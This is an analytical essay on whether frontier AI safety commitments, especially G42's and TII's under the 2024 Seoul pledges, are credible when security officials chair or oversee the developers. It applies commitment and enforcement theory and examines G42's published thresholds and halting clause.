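# How credible are frontier safety commitments from AI developers controlled by security officials?

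## What was promised, and by which developers

Frontier safety commitments are public promises by the developers of the most capable AI models about how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations agreed to when the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The organisations included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, an AI and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

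Those two jobs can conflict. G42 has promised to stop work on a model if it cannot make the model safe enough. If that happened with a model that was very useful for intelligence or defence, the chairman would have to weigh the company's promise against the state's interest in the model. The national security adviser is one of the officials who might be expected to hold a company to such a promise, but at G42 he is also the chairman. A milder version of the problem exists at a second Abu Dhabi signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre whose overseer also chairs a defence group.

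### The text of the Seoul commitments

The list of signatories later grew to 20, with the last names added in a February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All of them accepted the same wording, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces in full in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary and have no legal force of their own.

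Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a company document on severe risks, before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduces it, explain how the developer chose them, and give examples. Developers also agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

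Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It writes down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that is supposed to trigger stronger protection. The threshold might be that people with a basic biology degree do much better on the key laboratory steps with the model than with a search engine. The developer runs that comparison before release. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which lower the risk without removing the underlying ability. It might filter out questions about dangerous viruses and tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Testers then try to get round the filters. If they keep succeeding, the pause pledge bars the developer from releasing the model or developing it further while the risk stays above the stated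 level.

Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself stop a developer from going ahead. Under the Seoul text, organisations proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", residual risks being those that remain once safeguards are in place. The developer sets the threshold for intolerable risk, with advice, chooses the safeguards, and estimates the residual risk. A developer that badly wants to release a model can compromise on any of these decisions, and an outsider without access to the test results would have trouble telling whether its judgement was honest. Signatories may also revise their approach if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk.

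The commitments cover only "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This gives developers another way to avoid them, which matters more for those in Abu Dhabi than for those in San Francisco, because G42 and TII have mostly trailed the American leaders. Either could argue that a given model is not covered, and might be right, since a model well behind the leaders probably adds little danger beyond what the leaders' models already pose.

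The outside party mentioned most often in the text is the "home government", the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. Developers should, as appropriate, consider its test results, take its advice on thresholds, and share with it what they cannot publish. Anthropic and Google do not control their home government. G42's is the government of the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs the company. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, says he led a meeting of the council in October 2026. The UAE could assign another ministry to check G42, and G42 could invite independent testers, whom the text also mentions, but the text does not require either.

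### Shares, appointments and orders

"Controlling" an AI developer can mean owning its shares, appointing its leaders, or being able to give it orders. A government or an official often has some of these powers but not others.

Owning shares brings votes and a claim on profits, but someone else may hold the right to choose directors. At Anthropic, that right went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A government that owns no shares in a company and appoints none of its directors may still have the power to give it orders, because it can license the company's exports, buy its products or investigate its staff. An investor may lack that power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon heads, was one of the first backers of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. He therefore helps finance the computing power of OpenAI,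 a rival signatory, but has no evident say over whether it releases a model.

A corporate developer is one that private parties own and direct, even if it sells to the state. A state-owned developer is one that the state owns or funds and whose leaders it appoints. A dual-hatted developer is one whose chair or chief also holds a security or defence post, whoever owns the shares. This last definition depends on the post because it gives the state a way to convey its wishes to the company's leadership without a law, a contract or a shareholder vote.

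Anthropic and OpenAI are both corporate developers, although OpenAI has recruited from the security world. In 2024 it gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as US Army secretary in September, as senior counselor for national security, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Hires Former US Army Secretary for National Security Role* (2026). Neither man joined as chairman or chief executive, and as former officials they can lobby for a model's release but cannot order it in the name of the state. They do bring contacts and sympathies from the security world, and a sceptic could fairly say that those sympathies matter more than their titles.

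Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, is harder to classify. Its money comes from private investors and state-backed funds, and it has no publicly known security official as chair, so its ownership and leadership look closer to those of a corporate developer than to G42's. But the Chinese Communist Party and the state can direct a company without owning it, and it is unclear how far they direct Zhipu.

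### The Technology Innovation Institute

TII, which builds the Falcon family of language models, is the clearest example of a state-owned developer on the list. Its parent is the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. The ATRC's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, earlier founded DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company that became known for surveillance work. His official EDGE Group biography, *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai*, lists him as chairman of EDGE, a large defence and technology group, and as a member of the AI council that Tahnoon chairs. It also lists him as adviser to the UAE president on strategic research and advanced technology since April 2024, with the rank of minister.

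TII is state-owned, but it is dual-hatted only on a loose reading. Al Bannai heads the research council above the institute, which has its own chief executive, and he chairs an arms manufacturer, not an intelligence service. Still, that gives him defence interests, and the institute's own purpose may be less civilian than its work on language models would lead one to expect. Intelligence Online's *Des remous au sein de la R&D de défense du prince héritier* (2026), an article in a French publication on the intelligence world, described TII as an organisation dedicated to research for Emirati defence. It associated that work with Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohammed, and reported a power struggle at the top of the institute. If that is right, the two Abu Dhabi signatories have different princes behind them, and one signatory's promise is weak evidence about the other.

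At a government session in November 2026, Al Bannai said that direct cooperation between the armed forces and national industrial teams had speeded up development, according to Al Bayan's *في جلسة بحضور لطيفة بنت محمد.. فيصل البناي* (2026). Engineers helped install systems, watched how they performed in the field and improved them based on users' comments. His examples were drone components and an AI system that analyses satellite images; he did not mention Falcon. Three months earlier, the UAE president had named him to the committee overseeing a new national science programme, on which he sits with the minister of state for defence, as reported in Al Bayan's *رئيس الدولة يصدر قراراً بإنشاء البرنامج الوطني للعلوم والتقنيات المتقدمة* (2026). This is ordinary for a state that wants a defence industry, but it means that the official above TII spends much of his time speeding up useful technology,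 while a pause pledge is a promise to delay or abandon some technology.

When TII signed the Seoul text, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to open-source models, according to Stickings, in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*. Open release makes it more important to get the decision right the first time, because TII cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off when a danger appears.

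### G42 and the meaning of "controlled"

Of the dual-hatted developers, G42 is the clearest example and has the most private money and the most prominent outside investors. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, bought a minority stake for about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. Both figures appear in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, partly with the help of the Emirati embassy.

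Tahnoon chaired the board's year-end meeting for 2025. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press service, named six others who took part:

- Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft
- Egon Durban of Silver Lake
- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala
- Jassem Al Zaabi
- Martin Edelman
- Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive

The same announcement called Microsoft a "minority shareholder" and praised a $15.2 billion Microsoft investment. That sum is for Microsoft's wider programme in the UAE and is not the price of its stake in G42.

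Smith and Durban provide some check. A director can ask to see test results, vote against a release or resign in public, and no comparable outsider is known to sit on a body overseeing TII. But a minority director normally cannot stop a majority. Microsoft also has reason to keep its relationship with G42 friendly, since the two are partners in a large and growing cloud business.

It is established that Tahnoon is national security adviser and chairs G42, and that Microsoft and Silver Lake came in as minority investors. That he can decide what G42 does with a dangerous model is an inference. Establishing it would take a full shareholder list, a clause in the company's charter on who can dismiss Peng Xiao, or a documented case in which Tahnoon overruled the board. His chairmanship is weaker evidence than any of these, because many chairmen preside over meetings and leave the decisions to management.

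The inference that Tahnoon controls G42 is still a good one. CSIS described the relationship between G42's leaders and the government as "deeply interwoven" and the company as a national champion. Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president, and he has overseen much of the emirate's sovereign wealth. It is hard to picture G42's management releasing a model over his objection, or withholding one he had requested on national security grounds. TII is known to be under state control, but how much influence defence interests have within the state has to be inferred from the posts Al Bannai has held and from press reports.

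### Whether the offices are current

An argument based on who holds which job can quickly become outdated, and official responsibilities in Abu Dhabi do change. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* reported that Sheikh Khaled had taken charge of a new wealth fund that absorbed a $263 billion sovereign investor.

Tahnoon still holds his security post. Intelligence Online's *La fille du maître-espion d'Abu Dhabi étend son empire dans l'IA* (2026), dated 4 December, calls him national security adviser, and he has been active in the role. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يبحث مع مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني توسيع التعاون* (2026) reports that he discussed cooperation and regional stability with Jonathan Powell, his British counterpart, in early November. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*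 (2026) reports that he met Fialkow, a co-founder of the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, a couple of weeks earlier to discuss working together. The last firm confirmation that he chairs G42 is older, from the board meeting at the end of 2025, though Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) still linked him with the company in July.

Al Bannai was secretary general of the ATRC in September 2026, when he wrote about technology ties with Germany in Al Bayan's *فيصل البناي* (2026), and he was still titled presidential adviser in November. His chairmanship of EDGE is the least certain of these posts, because the company's undated biography of him mentions no event later than 2024. Newspaper reports from autumn 2026 also omit the post, possibly because the newspapers preferred to give his more prestigious titles.

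### A military task force with one man on both sides

In July 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command for the Middle East, announced an agreement with the UAE to set up Task Force Talon Synapse, which it called the first bilateral task force for speeding up military uses of AI. About 20 Americans and Emiratis with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity will work in Abu Dhabi on supporting intelligence, protecting critical infrastructure and monitoring regional security. The idea dates from the previous year, when CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, discussed it with Tahnoon, according to CENTCOM (2026). On 22 August the formal launch was still some weeks away, according to *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit* (Ata, 2026).

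In 2025 the chairman of a developer that had signed a pause pledge was discussing, in his other role, how to get AI to armed forces faster. This is about the most direct evidence of the overlap on the public record, but it is limited. CENTCOM did not name G42 as a supplier. It said only that its staff had met "AI industry leaders" and Emirati defence officials during a trip to the region in June, and a team of 20 people is small. It is also not unusual for an AI company to sell to a military. But when a corporate developer negotiates with a defence ministry, someone at the company can refuse and cite shareholders, staff or the company's reputation. If the Emirati state wanted a model that G42's own tests had flagged, Tahnoon would represent both the state and the company.

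His own expectations may add to the pressure. A foreign official told the CSIS researchers that Tahnoon believes AI will soon be able to do any job a human can, and that this will revolutionize economics and national security. The official is a single unnamed source, and Tahnoon had said nothing like this in public. If the account is accurate, he has more reason than most to fear an unsafe model, but also more reason to fear falling behind while others carry on.

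### The Emirati case for the arrangement

Emirati officials present the closeness of company and state as a source of trust. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, said in a May 2026 speech that the UAE has a "gold standard" for securing advanced technology, "with active oversight by both governments", meaning those of the UAE and the United States (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He said his country was willing to invest, to commit and "to be held accountable". G42's board also promised at its 2025 meeting to keep its technology in line with national values, security requirements and good governance.

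There is a stronger case than the one the ambassador made. A promise is not very credible if the person who makes it cannot carry it out. The head of a corporate developer who wants to pause has to contend with investors, and perhaps with a government that wants the product. Far fewer people could overrule Tahnoon. If he decided that a model was too dangerous, G42 would very likely stop, and the Emirati security services would be unlikely to bypass the company to get it. The UAE also depends on American chips and goodwill, which gives it a motive to be seen keeping its word.

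The same authority would also let him drop the promise just as easily, and with as little need to persuade anyone. The oversight Otaiba described involves a second government, which makes it really different from a purely domestic arrangement. But he was talking about securing advanced technology, much of it American, against misuse and theft. His speech did not address who would make G42 stop if it trained a model itself and found in testing that the model exceeded G42's own threshold.

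## What makes a promise binding: the theory of commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when keeping it conflicts with the maker's other interests. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises for more than half a century, mostly with central banks, kings, criminals and armies in mind. Their work applies to AI developers only by analogy, and the analogies fail in places.

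### Time inconsistency

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect it. People build houses there anyway, because they expect that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, and they are right. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to explain what economists now call time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics described this as the article's key insight.

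In their two-period model, people make a decision x₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. If the government could fix π₂ in advance, it would consider both how well the policy will work in the second period and how expecting it changes x₁. If the government waits until the second period, it ignores the effect on x₁ because people have already made that decision. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expectations do not affect x₁ or if changes in x₁ do not affect anyone's welfare.

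The government in this model wants what the public wants and considers the whole future at every step. It still does worse than a government that cannot change its plans, because nothing makes later decision-makers consider how expectations of their decisions affected earlier choices.

A pause pledge has the same structure. Signing one may help a developer win investment, chips or lighter regulation. By the time one of its models crosses a capability threshold, the developer already has most of those benefits, has paid for the training, and would mainly lose by shelving the model. So it can sign sincerely and still have good reason to back out later. Anthropic, a corporate developer, dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, citing collective action problems, according to an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A chair who holds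 a security post has a further reason to back out, since he may learn of a military threat that nobody foresaw at signing.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that removes the later choice, such as a ban on building in the flood plain. Safety frameworks look a little like rules, because they rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the developer adds safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. But the developer usually judges whether the threshold has been crossed, and it can change which safeguards it has promised. A chair who is also a state official could make that change as head of the company and then, as an official, decline to object.

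### Rulers who can change the rules

A ruler who makes the laws has particular trouble binding himself, because he can also repeal them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem through the English Crown's attempts to borrow money. In 1617 James I raised just under £100,000 at 10% interest for one year. After a year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years, and no principal until 1628. Suing was not much use, because the Star Chamber, a royal court, could reverse some judgments against the Crown, and the Stuart kings dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

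Before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30%. After it, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented wealthy people, including many of the sort who lent to the government. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take the increase in lending at lower rates as a sign that lenders now believed the promise to repay.

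Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the revolution. The later Stuarts had already borrowed over a million pounds before they suspended payments in 1672. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, asks whether the settlement changed the course of politics or merely summed up earlier changes.

North and Weingast describe two ways for a ruler to make a commitment believable: building a reputation by behaving well, or accepting constraints that prevent him from behaving badly. They found that reputation alone very rarely worked, because sooner or later the ruler needed money too badly to keep his word, usually because of war. When a regime's survival was at stake, its ruler cared less about future loans, so defaulting became more tempting. This is a worrying precedent for a developer whose chair also directs a security service, because dealing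 with threats to the state's survival is part of his routine work.

The comparison is limited because a lender knows when he has not been repaid, whereas a developer could break a pause pledge without anyone outside noticing. Lenders could also refuse the next loan, while most people a dangerous model might harm have nothing to withhold from its developer. But the English case suggests why a powerful official might accept an outside enforcer, meaning a party that the developer does not control and that can detect and punish a breach. Accepting Parliament's constraints allowed King William to borrow enough to fight a major war against France. A security official who also chairs an AI developer and wants foreign capital and chips might make a similar bargain.

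### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders often accept a loss, or the risk of one, to show that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader ties his hands if he arranges to suffer later for breaking his word, typically because voters or other domestic audiences would punish him. He sinks costs if he spends money up front that he cannot recover whatever he does next, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

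Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible when the model includes both effects.

Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the same distinction to promises of restraint in AI, where an actor ties its hands by ensuring that it would lose something by trampling an adversary. A developer that hires safety testers and builds a secure laboratory is sinking costs. The spending is some evidence that it cares about safety, but gives it no new reason to hold back a dangerous model, because the money is gone either way. A contract under which it would forfeit money or lose access to chips for releasing such a model does give it a new reason. Slantchev's point also applies here, since a heavily guarded data centre protects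 against theft but is also a good place to run a secret military model.

Tying hands works only if some audience can punish a broken promise. The head of a corporate developer may have to answer to shareholders, staff, customers and the press. A national security adviser in a monarchy has no voters to fear and probably faces little pressure from domestic newspapers, so his audience is mostly abroad. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign audiences may also have little influence if a state expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. But the same paper cites a survey experiment which found that audience costs can make assurances credible.

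### When a promise holds

A simple condition, adapted from the economics of law enforcement, puts these ideas together. A developer keeps its promise when

p × q × S ≥ G

- p is the chance that someone detects a breach.
- q is the chance that punishment follows once someone has detected it.
- S is the loss to the developer if punishment comes.
- G is the gain from breaking the promise, minus any harm that the breach itself would do to the person deciding.

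The left side is the expected loss. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off for it, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the simplest version, in which a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100. Becker used only the probability of conviction. Splitting that probability into p and q allows for breaches that everyone knows about but nobody punishes, like the king's unpaid loans.

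The numbers below are invented, to show how the condition works. They are not estimates for any real company.

| Illustrative case | p | q | S | G | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Weak detection and punishment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 4 | No |
| The same, with a larger penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 500 | 20 | 20 | Only just |
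| The same, with a small gain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Starting case, with a large gain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 30 | No |

Because the terms multiply, a low value for just one of them can be enough to break a promise. If p alone falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the starting case, the expected loss drops to 12. If q alone falls to 0.2, it drops to 10. Both losses are smaller than the gain of 20. With p and q both at 0.2, the promise fails unless S rises to 500 or G falls to 4. The last two rows show that a poorly policed developer with much less to gain can keep its promise while a better policed one breaks it.

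Deterrence depends on more than the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the probability than to the size, while the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. So a rare but enormous penalty might deter less than the third row implies. Stigler added that penalties must grow with the offence. If a developer would lose its chips for publishing a test report late, it would lose nothing more by releasing a dangerous model. He also listed promises to be "steadfast in crisis" among those that are difficult or impossible to enforce, and a pause pledge is close to such a promise.

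The terms can also change while a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that two countries agree on and monitor. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. In the paper's main example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the other side less time to react. The countries can sustain the agreement through month 18.9, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and a pause by one company differs from a treaty. Still, G would probably also rise for a company that pauses alone, as its competitors catch up or pull ahead.

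### How a security post could weaken a promise

The state can make a breach harder to detect. An employee who reveals a breach at a corporate developer risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. If the state classifies the test results that show the breach, the employee risks prison, and outside testers may need clearance from the security service that the developer's chair directs. But corporate developers are not very open either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve developers' frameworks a median score of 18% on 65 criteria based on risk management standards. Most of the companies had no dedicated risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

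Control over regulators and courts would lower q. Stigler argued that an enforcement agency needs incentives to enforce the law, as well as a mandate. A civil servant has little incentive to punish a company whose chairman is the national security adviser and may have a say over the agency's budget or the civil servant's next job. The Stuarts had to dismiss some judges before the rest became friendly, but a modern security chief might not have to do anything, because everyone can guess what he would prefer.

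Corporate developers set a low standard here too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability, and notes that a January 2025 executive order revoked earlier US federal safety requirements. American developers still face courts, legislators and newspapers that their chairs do not run. A foreign government can supply some of the enforcement missing at home, for example by withholding chip export licences.

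The largest effect may be on G. To the head of a corporate developer, falling behind a rival means losing customers and investors. A security official may believe that it means losing a war, or failing to stop an attack for which he would be responsible. If a model could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, that ability would make it both too dangerous to release and valuable to him. He might even be right to break the promise in an emergency, but outsiders would still have been wrong to rely on it.

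### How it could strengthen one

All of this assumes that the chair wants the dangerous model, but he may not, and he may have better reasons than a private executive for not wanting it. A company whose model helps someone start an epidemic can go bankrupt and leave most of the damage to others. The state has to deal with the epidemic, and the chair will probably have to explain why he let it happen. He may also receive intelligence about groups seeking such weapons, which would make the danger less abstract to him than to an executive reading a test report. If he expects a release to do him more harm than good, G is negative, and the promise holds even if p and q are both zero.

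A dual-hatted developer may also be under less commercial pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so competition tends to erode voluntary commitments. Pausing costs even more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that this cost gives developers strong reasons to comply only superficially. A company backed by a patient state could withhold a model for a year without running out of money or losing its investors.

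A single powerful chief can also force a halt where a divided company might not, as the Emirati case for the arrangement suggests. He can use the security service to protect a shelved model from thieves. The service could also watch the company's staff more closely than any outside auditor could, so he might easily detect a breach by managers even if foreigners never heard of it. Such an arrangement may have worked in the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the same officials ran the reactors and policed their safety.

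Which argument is stronger depends largely on the type of danger. An official has strong reason to keep a recipe for a virus away from terrorists, but much less reason to give up a tool for breaking into foreign computers if his own side controls it. So dual-hatting could make a developer's promises about biological weapons more credible and its promises about cyberattacks less so. It could also make the company more careful about public release while it builds the same model for the state, even though a pause pledge also covers development.

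### Two jobs for one person

Even an official who cares about both safety and speed may neglect one of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) studies employees who divide their attention among tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In the main version of the model, employees mind how much they work in total but not how they divide that work among tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. When an important task is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and not reward measurable results.

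An AI developer's measurable results include benchmark scores, sales and systems delivered to the armed forces. Safety is harder to measure, because success usually means that nothing happened. A ruler who judges his security adviser by how fast the country acquires AI may therefore discourage caution without intending to. Boards create the same problem when they reward chief executives for growth. The security post makes it worse only if military results are easier to see than commercial ones, or bring greater rewards.

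Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide tasks between two people. In their model, it is best to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. This supports separating the person who builds AI models from the person who decides whether they are safe. A defender of dual-hatting could cite another of their results, that each task should be one person's responsibility. That is a good argument for giving one official clear authority to stop an AI model, but it doesn't imply that the same official should be in charge of building it.

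The model assumes an employer who can set pay and design jobs, which only roughly describes a ruling family. The UAE's president can't realistically give his brother Tahnoon an incentive contract, but he can decide how many posts Tahnoon holds. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that limiting a person's other activities can substitute for rewards when performance in the main job is hard to measure.

### Soft budgets

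Fines and lost contracts deter a company only if it bears the losses itself. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe firms in planned economies that could count on the state to cover their losses. Later economists found the same pattern in market economies and explained it as another commitment problem. A funder wants to threaten in advance never to rescue a failing project, but once it has put money in, lending more often looks better than writing everything off, and the managers know this.

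In the starting case above, S was 100. If the state would quietly reimburse 80 of that, the real loss is 20 and the expected loss is 6, well below the gain of 20. Such a developer could still break its promise even with honest regulators and a high chance of being caught. But money cannot make up for every penalty. A fund with hundreds of billions of dollars can pay any fine, but it cannot easily replace advanced chips if the country that controls their export refuses to license them.

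A soft budget can also make the promise more credible by lowering the cost of keeping it. The same state that would pay a developer's fines could also pay for its pause, so G falls along with S. Which falls further depends on what the state wants to pay for.

### Predictions

Outsiders see only the breaches that somebody detects, so a clean record is weaker evidence that a developer keeps its promises if the developer is secretive than if it is open. Stigler gives the chance of at least one detection in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of detecting each offence. If a developer breaks its promises five times, the chance that its record still looks clean is 3% when p is 0.5 and 33% when p is 0.2.

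Better evidence would come from patterns that the two sides of the argument expect to differ:

- If secrecy is a serious problem, dual-hatted developers should publish fewer test results and admit fewer outside testers than corporate developers with similarly capable models. Equal openness would count against the sceptics.
- If control over regulators and courts matters, known breaches by dual-hatted developers should bring penalties from abroad and none at home. A single large fine from a domestic agency would be good evidence to the contrary.
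- If military value drives breaches, dual-hatted developers should loosen their promises around wars and arms programmes. Corporate developers should loosen theirs around funding rounds and rivals' releases.
- If officials take catastrophic risk seriously only when it comes from others, their companies should be strict about biological weapons and lax about cyberattacks. Equal strictness on both would suggest a more general caution.
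- If soft budgets matter, state-linked firms in other industries should respond less to fines than private firms do.
- If conflicting tasks matter, safety should improve when a government takes the policing of a dangerous programme away from the people who run it. Good long-term records at programmes that kept both jobs together would be evidence against this.
- If one powerful chief makes it easier to stop, a dual-hatted developer should at some point shelve a valuable model, at a visible cost, sooner than a corporate developer would. That can happen only once it has a model dangerous enough to cross its own threshold.

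## What the published frameworks say, and who can set them aside

On 6 February 2025, days before the summit in France, G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework. G42 developed it with help from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Abu Dhabi signatory, had published nothing comparable when SaferAI later assessed the signatories' frameworks. G42's was therefore the only framework from a developer whose chair holds a security post.

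### Thresholds and levels

G42's framework sets two danger thresholds, one biological and one cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it would help "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or would help to design new weapons that do far more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage.

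G42 first tests models on public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. If the results cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it runs deeper tests. It might ask people to do realistic but harmless laboratory work with and without the model, or let the model attack secured targets in a closed environment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that G42 gives no benchmark score at which a model counts as having a dangerous ability, so somebody at the company has to judge.

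According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), G42 also presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is known to be well below it. This saves expensive tests and is sensible for a company that trails the leaders, but it works less well for specialised models. A model that G42 had tuned to break into a particular make of phone might do poorly on a general hacking benchmark and still be dangerous.

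A model that crosses either threshold needs level 2 protection on two separate scales, one for safeguards against misuse and one for the security of the model's weights.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic measures, such as a published description of the model and a channel for reporting harm | No special measures; G42 may release the weights openly |
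| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft is highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups |
| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Weights resist concerted, state-backed theft; several people must approve sensitive operations |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | Weights resist concerted, state-backed theft; G42 has yet to define the measures |

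At security level 3, G42's framework requires several people to approve sensitive operations, which is its most interesting rule for a company with this chairman. If this rule covered copying the weights, no single person, however senior, could take them without others knowing. But neither of the current thresholds requires level 3. G42 promises to add a more advanced threshold, with stronger protection, once a model reaches one of the current ones.

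When G42 launched its framework, it also listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those its thresholds would assess. The framework itself mentions autonomous operation only as a possible later addition, and gives healthcare and defence as examples of sectors where it might matter. So a system that chose military targets without supervision would not cross a G42 threshold for that reason alone.

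### When G42 has to stop

Under the halting clause, G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required deployment level. If it cannot reach the required security level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

If a model could guide a novice through making a virus and testers keep defeating its filters, G42 must restrict its deployment but can keep making it more capable, provided its weights are well guarded. The Seoul text is stricter, because it rules out both development and deployment when a developer cannot bring the risk below its threshold. G42 could correctly reply that a locked-up model does not help terrorists, but that argument is weaker if the concern is what the model's owners, or their government, might do with it.

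"Restricted" is also vague. It could mean that nobody outside the company gets the model, or that only approved customers do, who might include an army or an intelligence service. The halting clause has no exception for government or military use, but it does not clearly cover such use either.

On a strict reading, G42 cannot give a security service a model that has crossed the cyber threshold to use as a hacking tool, because at deployment level 2 no user should be able to automate powerful attacks with it. But G42 describes the deployment levels as a way of "denying bad actors access" to dangerous abilities under the terms of the intended deployment, which allows a more lenient reading. G42 presumably would not regard an Emirati ministry as a bad actor, and supplying one could be the intended deployment. The security levels would not settle the matter, because they protect the weights against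 theft, not against a transfer that G42 agrees to.

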